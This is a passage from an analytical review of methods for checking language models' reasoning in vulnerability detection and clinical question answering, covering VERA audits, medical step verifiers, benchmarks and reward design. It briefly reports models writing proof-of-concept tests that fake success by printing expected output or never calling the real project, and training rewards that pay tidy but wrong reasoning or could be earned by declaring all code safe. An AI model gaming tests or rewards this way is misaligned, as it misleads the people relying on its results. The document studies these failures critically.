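### The test with seeded errors

Hu and colleagues tested VERA by inserting errors into records written by Sonnet 5. They deleted operations, reversed state changes, flipped verdicts and made ten other kinds of change, producing 2,768 altered records. They then compared VERA with judge models that received the same records and the same eight categories but had no fixed checks.

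The table compares VERA with the judge Mistral Large on the six stages that rely mainly on programs. The ranges cover five types of bug. An off-target flag is one that a stage raises on a record whose seeded error belongs to another stage.

| Stage | VERA: recall | VERA: off-target flags | Mistral alone: recall | Mistral alone: off-target flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 53–68% | 0% | 98–100% | 0–2% |
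| Paths | 100% | 0% | 99–100% | 9–26% |
| Dead code | 44–91% | 0% | 100% | 15–22% |
| Trace coverage | 59–71% | 0% | 94–100% | 0–1% |
| State transitions | 100% | 1–5% | 100% | 0–1% |
| Verdict | 100% | 0–2% | 89–100% | 14–19% |

VERA caught every seeded error in path names, state transitions and verdicts, but missed about a third of the errors in trace coverage and scope. The text reports 91.5% recall for trace coverage, but the table shows 59% to 71%.

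Hu and colleagues write that VERA matches or outperforms the judge models on every stage that relies on programs. This is broadly true for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which missed many errors or raised many off-target flags, but not for Mistral, which found far more scope and coverage errors than VERA with almost no off-target flags. Hu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high recall to excessive flagging, but that explanation fits only the paths, dead-code and verdict stages. A better design might use Mistral for scope and coverage and fixed checks for paths and verdicts.

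VERA's recall varies widely in the two stages that depend on a judge model. On assumptions, it was 20% to 55% with GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and 90% to 100% with Mistral. On aliases, it ranged from 17% to 100%, but these results are very uncertain because the published percentages are consistent with as few as 28 altered records in total. The false belief about `cache_remove` is an unsupported assumption, and stage 2 would often miss such a belief if there were no errors for the other stages to catch.

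VERA's low rates of off-target flags also do not show how often it wrongly flags sound reasoning in ordinary use. Where possible, the researchers used base records in which VERA had found no errors, and otherwise they used records with only warnings. They also excluded errors already present before the change. A fixed check that passed the original record will usually pass it again after a change elsewhere, so low rates are expected in this test.

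Seeded errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Three judge models listed the errors they saw in 3,000 unaltered records, without knowing VERA's eight error types. Nearly all of the 41,365 errors they listed fitted one of these types, which supports the list. But about 91% of the path errors involved vague conditions for taking a path. As the paper describes it, stage 3 only checks whether the record declares each path name. A model could declare a path properly and still get its condition wrong, for example by writing that an error branch runs when a pointer is valid.

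DeepSeek-V3 listed 20,948 errors, about twice as many as either of the other two judges listed in the same records. No human checked these lists, so they show what kinds of errors the judges report but not how common those errors are.

### What the 87% figure compares

The abstract's 87% is the share of VERA's flagged records that the free-form judge passed, with VERA's flags taken as the correct answers. If VERA flags a harmless omission and the judge ignores it, that counts as a miss for the judge.

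The two methods also seem to have examined different texts. As the paper describes the experiment, the judge reads an explanation in free prose, while VERA reads a structured record that the same model wrote separately. An error in one may not exist in the other. For example, the prose has no declared path names to get wrong and no separate list of weaknesses that could contradict the verdict. In one example in the paper, however, the judge reads the record itself, so it is unclear whether the experiment always followed the description.

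The published rates of agreement do not support 87% either. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, both methods found an error in 32% of cases and they disagreed in 61%. Even if VERA had raised the flag in every disagreement, the judge would have missed 61 of the 93 cases VERA flagged in every 100, or 66%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for DeepSeek-V3 and 59% for Mistral.

The judges still read free prose, but when the prompt required them to go through VERA's eight categories, they and VERA both found errors in 78% to 91% of cases, up from 20% to 38%. The judges flagged far more problems in trace coverage than VERA did, but reported a contradictory verdict in at most 5% of cases, compared with 65% for VERA.

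Some of those contradictions may come from an ambiguous label on the form. In one record, Sonnet 5 sets a pointer to null, uses it in the next step and marks the null-pointer rule as "satisfied". VERA counts this as a contradiction because "satisfied" is supposed to mean that the code is safe. A model could also take it to mean that the conditions for the bug are met, in which case its reasoning would be sound and only the label would be wrong. Each model failed the verdict stage in 50% to 69% of its records, so it would be worth checking how the models understood this label.

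### Using the audit as a filter

Hu and colleagues suggest that security analysts could run VERA to filter out hallucinated reports before acting on the rest. This would reduce false alarms only if wrong verdicts failed the audit more often than right ones. The table shows how often records failed each stage.

| Stage | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% |
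| Dead code | 0% | 0% |
| Trace coverage | 31% | 31% |
| State transitions | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict | 64% | 59% |

Correct and incorrect verdicts fail at almost the same rates, and where the rates differ, correct verdicts fail slightly more often. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 reports have the correct verdict and an analyst keeps only the reports that pass the verdict stage. The analyst then has 216 reports with the correct verdict and 164 with an incorrect one, so the share with the correct verdict falls from 60% to 57%.

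Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. The manual audit makes this plausible, but the results in the table could also arise if many of the flagged errors have little to do with the verdict. A record that omits an irrelevant pointer fails stage 1 even if the rest of the argument is sound. Experts would have to read a sample of flagged records to distinguish between these explanations, and the paper reports no such check on unaltered records.

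VERA's very high flag rate supports the same conclusion. VERA and Mistral's category-by-category judge both found errors in the same 91% of cases, so VERA flagged at least 91%. VERA and the free-form DeepSeek judge both found no errors in 7%, so VERA flagged at most 93%. An analyst who set aside every flagged report would have fewer than one in ten left.

VERA found a reasoning error in 98% of the cases involving the 103 safe functions that all six models had called vulnerable. This is only five to seven percentage points above the general rate, so it is not strong evidence that VERA can recognise false alarms. The verdict stage gives a better signal, with failures in 82% of these cases compared with about 62% of safe functions overall. However, VERA still cannot single out the false alarms, because it also fails most ordinary records.

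In half of the pairs of vulnerable and patched code, both versions failed the verdict stage in the same way, compared with about 38% expected if the failures were independent. Hu and colleagues see this as a sign that models react to the general pattern of the code. But the two versions usually differ by only a few lines, so some repetition is natural even in careful reasoning.

A flag can also result from an excerpt that is too short. To confirm that a program never releases a resource, such as an open file, a reviewer has to follow every path to its end, and some paths leave the excerpt. The models reported this bug in 75% of real cases but also in 73% of safe functions, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. In some records they invented a release operation that the excerpt did not contain. The remedy is to supply the rest of the code, because neither the model nor VERA can determine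 whether the resource is released without seeing it.

VERA is therefore more useful for directing a reader than for sorting reports. An analyst who has already decided to investigate the cache function would benefit from a note that the excerpt doesn't show `cache_remove` freeing anything. The analyst can confirm the note in a minute, and it leads towards the real bug.

### How often the stated cause is wrong

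A stricter study found a much lower rate of flawed explanations. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their patched versions. Experts had verified the root cause of each vulnerability, and GPT-5 judged whether a model's explanation gave the same cause. Checked against expert labels, GPT-5 was wrong on 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches.

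Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong cause. The share was 34.6% with a basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of weakness. In one case, a call to the copying function `strncpy` reads past the end of a piece of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the code vulnerable but blamed a later call to `sprintf` and praised the `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer who relied on this explanation would probably fix the wrong line.

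Several differences could account for the gap between 30% and VERA's 91% to 93%. Lu and colleagues used different models, and they accepted an explanation with a faulty intermediate step if it reached the right cause, while VERA fails a record for a single omission. Applying both measures to the same explanations would show how many of VERA's flags concern something that would mislead a developer.

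Even when a model correctly explains the cause of a bug, its explanation can depend on superficial features of the code. Lu and colleagues altered 100 simple programs without affecting their bugs, for example by renaming variables and adding code that does nothing. With the basic prompt, the models' F1 score for verdicts with correct reasoning fell by an average of 26.7 points. Auditing a single explanation would not reveal this weakness.

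In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found fewer invented facts than Hu and colleagues did. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched code, the model deepseek-chat was almost always right about individual lines of code. Its mistakes were omissions and poor judgements. This was a small test of one model, but it suggests that checking whether each cited fact exists will miss many mistakes.

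Liu and Gao's main experiment shows how the results of an analysis tool can mislead a model. They gave models notes about the code, some of them false. A false note that a safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A false note that a check was missing did little harm, because the models usually looked for the check and found it. If models treat audit results the same way, a faulty record that VERA passes could mislead a second model more than a sound record that VERA flags.

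It helped to check the notes against the code in a separate call and then show the model which notes the code contradicted. When the notes contained false assurances, this check raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions from 54% to 66%. Qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. Telling the model to be suspicious of the notes initially seemed to help even more, but most of the improvement disappeared on new functions.

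### A detector that nobody scored on its explanations

Many vulnerability detectors write out their reasoning, but researchers usually score only the result. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces from two larger models. Each larger model analyzed each piece of code eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest trace that ended in the right answer, without checking whether its reasoning was sound.

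They scored the finished model on its verdict and the type of weakness. Its F1 was 0.72 for Python, 0.74 for C and 0.87 for Java, a language it was not trained on. Requiring the right type screens out some bad explanations, such as one that names a different weakness, but it would not catch the false account of the cache function, where both the verdict and the type are correct.

Writing out its reasoning helped the model with unfamiliar bugs. On types of Python weakness that were not in the training data, it scored 0.72, while a version trained to answer directly scored 0.50. On the full Python test, which included familiar types, the direct version scored higher, at 0.80.

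In one false alarm, the model examined a function that checks that a file exists and then opens it. The model warned that an attacker could replace the file with a link after the check but before the function opens it. It described the code correctly, but the file is probably in a protected system directory where an ordinary user cannot create links. VERA would have to catch this error in stage 2, where its performance depends most on the judge.

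Nie and colleagues also built an agent that fetches related functions as it works. It found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular projects, and these discoveries are valuable regardless of how good the explanations are. In a comparison on five other projects, a system received credit for a vulnerability if it flagged at least one function that the official patch had changed. This rule makes it easier for a model that flags many functions to receive credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions in one project that had two known vulnerabilities.

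### Confirming a bug by running the code

Running a program can show that a bug exists without relying on a model's explanation. A fuzzer feeds a program many varied inputs to make it fail, and tools such as AddressSanitizer stop the program when it misuses memory. Nie and colleagues found that fuzzers avoided false positives but discovered relatively few vulnerabilities when run for 24 hours on each entry point. The fuzzers also revealed little about which functions were at fault and why.

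MITRE makes a similar point about tools like AddressSanitizer, which report the error condition but not the mistake that led to it. With a suitable input, such a tool would stop the cache function at step 5, when the program reads the freed name. Anyone who recorded only that a use-after-free had occurred would think this confirmed the model's whole report, including its false explanation. Checking where the failure occurred would show that the explanation was wrong, because the model had placed the bug in step 3.

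The location of a failure does not always identify its cause. A use-after-free can result from an earlier error elsewhere, such as an incorrect reference count, and a fix at the point of failure may leave that error in place. If the program does not fail, the bug may still exist, because the test input may not have reached the faulty code.

Models increasingly write the tests as well, and a test can appear to succeed without triggering the vulnerability. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes tests that only print the expected result, and others that contain their own copy of the vulnerable code and never call the real project. Some use a feature of the software as intended and report the result as an attack.

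Careful controls can make such tests reliable. In *SmartPoC* (2025), which covers blockchain programs, a model adds checks to the test, but the result depends on what happens when the test runs. Experts agreed with more than 98% of the confirmed vulnerabilities. The system also screens each test for cheating before running it, although a test that subtly changes the target's behaviour may still get through. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the test runs the project's own unmodified code, then compare the point of failure with the explanation.

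## Checking clinical reasoning step by step

VERA can confirm from the code that a function frees a block of memory, but clinical arguments rarely allow such definite checks. Symptoms fit several diseases, test results can mislead, and doctors often have to start treatment before they know the diagnosis. Unlike a mathematical step, which either follows from the premises or doesn't, a clinical step such as "a heart attack is the most likely cause of this chest pain" can be sound even if the patient turns out to have a blood clot in the lung.

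Different sound arguments can also reach the same answer. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) call this path multiplicity in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. In their example, an English guideline and a Brazilian one reach the same recommendation on when to use high-sensitivity troponin, a blood test for heart damage, in patients with chest pain, but through different sequences of decisions. A verifier given only one guideline might reject a trace that followed the other. They also describe a path–answer gap, in which a trace follows a guideline correctly without settling the question, for instance because the guideline's path ends with ordering a test and the question is about treatment.

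One proposed training method compares a model's reasoning with several generated paths and gives credit for agreement only when the final answer is right. On cancer cases, it scored about three percentage points higher than the best competing method in both accuracy and adherence to guidelines. It only partly solves the problem that a case can have several valid reasoning paths, because it weights each generated path by how much of one annotated reference path it covers. A valid path that shares no steps with the reference therefore earns little or no credit. The method also measures agreement by shared words, so it can treat a path that recommends surgery and one that advises against it as similar.

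Omissions may be the greatest difficulty. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models and clinical AI tools on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. The recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors left out something the patient needed. *IatroBench* (2026) similarly found that six models all had higher average harm scores for what they left out than for what they got wrong.

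### Verifiers that consult medical sources

VeriCoT, the solver-based checker, added very little on biomedical questions, where a model had to supply much of the background knowledge. Medical verifiers can look that knowledge up instead. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, trained a process reward model to do this:

1. A model writes 16 traces for each of about 11,700 questions, most of them from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing examination.
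2. A search program uses the question and a trace to find relevant passages in guidelines, textbooks and research.
3. A large judge model reads the passages, the question, the correct answer and the trace, and labels each step as correct or incorrect.
4. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learns to predict these labels from the same material without the correct answer.

In use, the score of a trace is the score of its worst step.

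One training example concerns a woman with an overactive thyroid and double vision. The trace first correctly links her symptoms to thyroid disease, but step 5 attributes her eye problems to overactive nerves. A retrieved passage links double vision to the eye inflammation of Graves' disease, an autoimmune condition. The judge accepted the first two steps and rejected step 5, as a medical expert had done. Labeling by sampled continuations scored the first two steps at or near zero, because hardly any continuation reached the right answer.

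Experts also labelled 180 steps from traces on six questions. On the three hard questions, the judge's labels correlated at 0.71 with the experts' labels, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 for labels from sampled continuations. This supports the training labels, but the judge was given the correct answers and the finished verifier is not. The verifier also bases its search on a randomly chosen trace, so if that trace leads toward the wrong diagnosis, the search may return passages about the wrong disease.

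*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Med-TIV, a verifier that runs its own searches. Med-TIV reads a reasoning trace, writes a query, reads the results and can search again before it gives a verdict. It searches research abstracts and textbooks, which may lack recent findings and regional guidelines. It passes or fails the whole trace, with a written critique, and does not score each step. Training rewards it for a correct verdict in the required format, so a correct verdict with a mistaken critique earns full credit.

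*MAPLE* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses Med-PRM's scores to train the model that writes the traces. It trains on the test questions themselves, without an answer key, and consults no new sources. For each question, the model writes several traces, and a program converts each trace's lowest step score into a weight between 0 and 1. The program then adds up the weights for each answer and treats the answer with the highest total as correct. Suppose three traces recommend surgery, with weights of 0.2 each, and two recommend heparin, with weights of 0.8 each. Heparin wins by 1.6 to 0.6, although a majority vote would have chosen surgery. Training then rewards every trace that recommends heparin, including any that reached it through a bad step.

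### Gains over a majority vote

The table shows the share of correct answers on MedQA. In the last column, the verifier helps choose among 64 traces for Med-PRM and up to 32 for Med-TIV. For MAPLE, that column shows the trained model's result when Med-PRM picks the best trace.

| System | Model that writes the traces | Single trace | Majority vote | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.79% | 74.86% | 78.24% |
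| Med-PRM | Meerkat-8B | 66.65% | 76.04% | 80.35% |
| Med-TIV | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.96% | 66.38% | 75.26% |
| Med-TIV | AlphaMed-7B | 71.01% | 74.23% | 75.65% |
| Med-TIV | Qwen2.5-32B | 73.21% | 75.26% | 75.96% |
| MAPLE | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.79% | 68.25% | 73.02% |

Much of the improvement comes from generating many traces and taking a vote, which needs no verifier. With Meerkat-8B, voting adds 9.4 percentage points and Med-PRM adds another 4.3. On top of voting, Med-TIV adds 8.9 points for the weakest model in its tests but only 0.7 for the strongest.

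Med-PRM and Med-TIV both did better than earlier verifiers. Yun and colleagues report averages across seven medical tests of 73.5% for Med-PRM and 71.1% for MedS³, a medical process reward model trained on sampled continuations. Zhang and colleagues compared all three verifiers on MedQA, where MedS³ reached 64.9%, Med-PRM 70.0% and Med-TIV 75.3%. They also report a 32% relative improvement on the harder test MedXpertQA, where accuracy rose from a low 12.2% to 16.0%.

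Search contributed little to these gains. In a separate comparison, a version of Med-TIV without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. Med-TIV reached 72.1% with only four traces per question, while Med-PRM needed 32 to reach 70.0%. Using fewer traces saves most of the computation needed to write them, but the comparison leaves out the computation used by Med-TIV's searches.

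MAPLE's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Using Med-PRM to choose the best trace, without further training, gave 71.43% on the same MedQA questions. The published percentages fit a test of 126 questions, so MAPLE's lead would be two questions. Its leads of three and four points on two other tests seem to be three and four questions. A majority vote of the trained model scored 68.25% on MedQA, the same as before training. Fan and colleagues report a larger gain on a fourth test, MMLU-Med, but the scores there seem to come from question sets of different sizes.

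All the models in the table are small and now old. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, answered 94% of the MedQA questions correctly without a verifier. It is still unclear whether these verifiers would help current models, and Med-TIV's shrinking gains give some reason to doubt it.

### Errors inserted into medical reasoning

Answer scores do not show which faulty steps a verifier catches. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedPRMBench* with 6,500 medical questions, each with one correct reasoning trace and one that contains inserted errors. They first marked in each correct trace which evidence supports which conclusion, which steps others depend on and which steps matter for safety. Language models then inserted errors of 14 types. Some errors add material, such as a circular argument or an invented test result. Others change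 existing material, for example by altering a number or ignoring the patient's circumstances. Others remove a safety check, a necessary step or a possible diagnosis.

In one trace, the inserted error is an invented result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours. Later steps rely on the result, but the trace still ends with the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma, a type of ovarian tumour.

Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. Two physicians independently labelled a sample and agreed on 84.7% of steps. The team kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and removed 1,600 questions whose corrections lacked that support. This filter may have made the test easier for models, because it excludes cases in which a physician identified a problem that most of the models did not.

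The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising correct ones. Verifiers that behave very differently can get similar scores, so the table also shows how often each verifier flagged faulty and correct steps. All figures come from traces with inserted errors. Values marked "about" are calculated from the other published scores.

| Verifier | PRMScore | Faulty steps flagged | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
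|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6 | 75.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% | about 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5% | about 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 41.5% | about 15% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% | about 60% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7% | 84.1% |

Med-PRM catches more faulty steps than GPT-5.4 but also flags most of the correct ones. It may still be useful for ranking traces, since ranking requires only that better traces score higher, but it would be nearly useless as an alarm for clinicians at this threshold. Even with GPT-5.4, only about one in ten sound traces with eight steps would pass without a flag, assuming that it flagged a quarter of the steps in sound traces too and that the flags were independent. Verifiers trained on mathematics miss most faulty steps, and the best one found only 31.7% of them.

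The specially trained verifier is far more selective, and flagged at least one step in only 2.0% of the correct traces. But it had trained on 6,870 questions with errors made in the same way, so it may do worse on mistakes that models make naturally. It also missed certain types of error much more often than others:

| What the inserted error does | Faulty steps the trained verifier found |
|---|---|
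| Alters a number | 97.5% |
| Dismisses valid alternatives | 96.8% |
| Adds a misleading detail | 95.5% |
| Removes a safety check | 68.8% |
| Replaces a medical fact | 67.2% |
| Deletes a step that later ones need | 53.4% |

Two of the three weakest results are for errors where the trace leaves something out. Adding traces with removed safety checks to the training data raised recall for that error by 20 percentage points, but also increased the share of correct traces with a false alarm by 1.6 points. Adding traces with deleted steps raised recall for that error by only 7.4 points.

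The benchmark also grades the severity of errors, based on how many steps an error disrupts and how important those steps are for safety. It puts 97.3% of the flawed traces in the two most serious categories, so the grades are of little use for testing whether verifiers catch dangerous errors more reliably than minor ones. On 700 traces with milder errors and unchanged answers, eight of nine leading general models scored lower than on the full test, though the average drop was only 1.5 points.

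Catching more faulty steps may not improve answers much. When Zheng and colleagues used their verifier's scores to weight votes among 64 traces, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points over an ordinary vote. Picking the trace with the best score usually did worse than voting.

### What clinicians find in the reasoning

Researchers can insert errors to test what a verifier detects, but clinicians have to read unaltered reasoning to find out which errors models usually make. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) gave four models nine difficult kidney cases. The models received each case in three stages and completed nine tasks, from summarising the problem to planning for a sudden deterioration. Four kidney specialists scored the responses without knowing which model had written them, giving 0 for incorrect,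 1 for reasonable but suboptimal and 2 for correct.

The published scores seem to be the sum of the four ratings, with a maximum of 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.57, GPT-o3 7.39, DeepSeek-R1 7.13 and Llama 4 Maverick 6.23. Across the models, scores were lowest for listing possible diagnoses (6.56) and planning treatment (6.58), and highest for summarising the case and updating the diagnosis once test results were available (both 7.50). In one case, the models did not adapt their treatment plans well enough after the patient developed nocardiosis, a serious infection.

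These differences are uncertain because the specialists' ratings had a reliability of only 0.36, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The paper also reports an average of 8.00 for Gemini on interpreting tests, with variation between scores, which looks impossible if the maximum is 8.

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar examined DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces on 100 MedQA questions. The model answered 93 correctly, and a clinician analysed the reasoning behind the seven errors. In one, the trace correctly identifies a blocked leg artery and the need to restore blood flow, but chooses surgery without first giving heparin to stop the clot from growing. In another, the trace wrongly rules out the drug indomethacin for a baby with a heart defect because the baby is five weeks old.

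The paper's classification of errors is not always convincing. For a baby with green vomit, it attributes the error to anchoring, meaning that the model fixed on one diagnosis and neglected evidence against it. But it also notes that the model reached the correct explanation in its reasoning trace and got only the final answer wrong. Comparing the reasoning with the answer would have caught this. In a case of flushing caused by the drug niacin, the paper criticises the model in one passage for blaming rare tumours and credits it in another with ruling them out.

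Moëll and colleagues also suggest treating long reasoning traces as a warning sign, since traces averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for correct ones. Their proposed threshold of 5,000 characters is based on only seven wrong answers, so it needs testing on new cases. Harder questions may lead to both longer traces and more errors.

Experts can also help by writing down what a good argument should contain. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, collected step-by-step rationales from medical experts for 500 difficult questions. A judge model then checked whether a model's reasoning supported each of the experts' steps:

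score = expert steps that the trace supports / all expert steps

The correlation between these scores and experts' own grading was 0.68 to 0.87 for the twelve models tested. When the judge had the correct answer but no expert rationale, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, and the judge scored the models far too high, with averages of 0.82 to 0.91 compared with 0.45 to 0.76 from experts. Judging all 500 questions took GPT-4o-mini 52 minutes and experts about 62 hours.

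The judge and the human graders may have agreed partly because they checked for the same steps. According to one passage of the paper, the graders decided for themselves which steps were necessary, but according to another, they checked for the same expert steps that the judge received. The score doesn't penalize extra errors, so a trace that contained every expert step and one dangerous false claim could get full marks. A valid argument that used different steps could score badly. MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score from experts, 0.76, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69%.

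Most of the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence covers related questions with different methods. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five deliberately difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones, and all three missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. Five scenarios are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the result suggests that newer models still leave out important things.

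*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) comes closer to a replication. It found that leading models used as judges often disagreed with physicians and with each other. A smaller model, trained on a few examples of physicians' grading, scored consistently with physicians and reproduced the main findings of five influential studies without new human grading. In the test by Ismail and colleagues, however, general models matched experts' decisions on 93% to 95% of criteria. Those models had a detailed list of what to look for, which again suggests that the quality of the grading standard matters as much as the quality of the judge.

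Physicians can also compare models' reasoning when the models reach the same correct answer. In *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared GPT-5.0 with a small model trained on guidelines, using 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians did not know which model had written each response. The paper reports that the training improved the reasoning in ways they could see.

### Which check catches which error

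DeepSeek R1's mistakes illustrate four kinds of error that need different checks. None of these studies ran all the checks on the same traces, so the table's pairings of errors with checks are based partly on how each check works.

| Error | Example | Most suitable check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | A false age limit for indomethacin | A verifier that consults current guidelines | The search may find nothing relevant, or an outdated rule |
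| Faulty inference | Treating a change in the lung's arteries as the cause of a disease when it is an effect | A step verifier, or a program for calculations and explicit rules | The verifier may flag many sound steps |
| Premature commitment to one diagnosis | Returning to one explanation for a baby's vomiting although its late onset does not fit | A required list of alternatives, with evidence for and against each, checked against the patient's record | The model may fill in the list to support its first choice |
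| Omission | Surgery without heparin first | A list of necessary steps from experts or a guideline | Someone has to write the list and recognise when it applies |

Repeating the question is a poor test for premature commitment, because every run may settle on the same wrong diagnosis. The trained verifier in MedPRMBench caught nearly all the inserted statements that dismissed alternative diagnoses, but it has no such statement to flag when a model never mentions the right diagnosis. A clinician asked to list the alternatives before seeing the model's answer would have a better chance of noticing what is missing.

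Expert rationales work well for testing models on known cases, but none exists for a new patient. Guidelines and general rubrics are more practical there. *FaithMed* (2026), for example, scores reasoning steps against criteria designed by clinicians. Such criteria can require a model to look for missing information, but only the kinds their designers foresaw.

### From benchmark scores to clinical decisions

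None of these results shows that a step check improves patient care or clinicians' decisions. The studies of Med-PRM, Med-TIV and MAPLE scored answers to test questions, and MedPRMBench measured the detection of inserted errors. The specialists and other experts graded models' reasoning but did not use a step check when treating patients.

The randomized study in *First, do NOHARM* measured physicians' decisions, but it tested help from a chatbot, not step-by-step checking of reasoning. Wu and colleagues asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for six cases each. The physicians could not use AI for two cases, could consult GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any resource for the other two. Their plans scored higher when AI was available. But the physicians often left out useful recommendations from the AI, and their plans scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

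A step check could remind physicians of such recommendations, or it could distract them with false alarms. A trial would need to give physicians the same model with and without the check and compare their decisions. If it used test cases, as Wu and colleagues did, it still would not show better care, because the physicians would be writing plans and not treating the patients.

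## Training models on the results of the checks

Developers can also use a check while they build a model, by training the model to write traces that pass. There are three common ways to do this:

- Keep only the traces that pass, and train the model to imitate them.
- Pair a passing trace with a failing one for the same question, and train the model to prefer the first.
- Let the model write new traces, give each a reward based on the check, and make highly rewarded traces more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

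Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT's verdicts in the first two ways. The third gives the check the most influence, because the model keeps trying new ways to earn the reward.

### What the reward pays for

A simple reward has one term for the answer and one for the reasoning:

R = a + w · c

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the check's score from 0 to 1, and w is the weight given to that score. Suppose the check is based only on the text, and the model writes two traces for the dosing example. One reaches 300 mg after a false start and a skipped line, so c is 0.4. The other miscopies the body weight as 66 kg but makes no further errors and reaches 330 mg, so c is 1.

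| Weight w | Right but untidy | Tidy but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The wrong trace wins once w exceeds about 1.67. With any weight below 1, a wrong answer can never beat a right one.

A small weight is not always enough, however. A popular training method called GRPO compares each trace with others that the model wrote for the same question:

advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

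If the model writes four traces that all miscopy the weight, with check scores of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the answer term is 0 for all four. w then cancels out, and the tidiest trace gets an advantage of 1.41 whether w is 2 or 0.05. Training therefore rewards only tidiness on questions that the model always gets wrong.

One remedy is to multiply the two terms, so that a wrong answer gets no reward. Another is to calculate a separate advantage for each term and apply the weight afterwards.

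### Rewarding a complete argument about code

Lu and colleagues, who found that 30% of correct security verdicts rested on the wrong cause, also developed the training method DAGVul (February 2026). The model writes its reasoning as a graph that starts from facts in the code and ends in a verdict, and each step names the earlier steps it depends on. The reward has two parts. A program tests whether every path from a fact leads to a verdict, and DeepSeek-R1 judges whether the verdict matches the known cause.

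Two models with 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate 8,157 such graphs, then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,178 examples. The table gives their F1 scores on 57 vulnerable and 57 patched pieces of code. A vulnerability counts as found only if the model also gives the right cause. The guided prompt names the type of weakness.

| Model and prompt | Imitation only | Structure reward | Conclusion reward | Both rewards |
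|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic | 63.37 | 59.70* | 64.71 | 70.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, guided | 70.00 | 71.79* | 75.47 | 77.50* |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, basic | 56.31 | 58.95 | 59.79 | 61.05 |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, guided | 68.47 | 71.15 | 72.90 | 78.90 |

The combination has the highest score in every row, but the three figures marked with an asterisk cannot be compared with the rest. Their published percentages are consistent with only 73 to 77 scored outputs instead of 114, apparently because Lu and colleagues left out responses without a valid conclusion. If the missing vulnerable samples count as misses, the score of 77.50 falls to about 66, below the score for the conclusion reward alone.

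In the other three rows, the structure reward mainly reduced false alarms. With the basic prompt, Qwen found 33 of the 57 vulnerabilities with or without the reward, but its false alarms fell from 12 to 3 with it. With the guided prompt, Llama found 43 vulnerabilities with the reward and 39 without it, and its false alarms fell from 11 to 9, but these differences could be due to chance.

Training improved the model's ability to complete graphs much more than its ability to find bugs. Qwen's share of complete graphs rose from 33% to 73%. With the basic prompt, Qwen found 32 vulnerabilities when it wrote graphs without any training and 33 after the full training, although its false alarms fell from 17 to 3.

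Lu and colleagues also considered that a model might earn the structure reward by declaring everything safe, because that is easier to argue. To counter this, they also rewarded the model for correctly finding vulnerabilities, and they saw no shift towards "safe" verdicts after training.

### Rewarding each stage of a clinical argument

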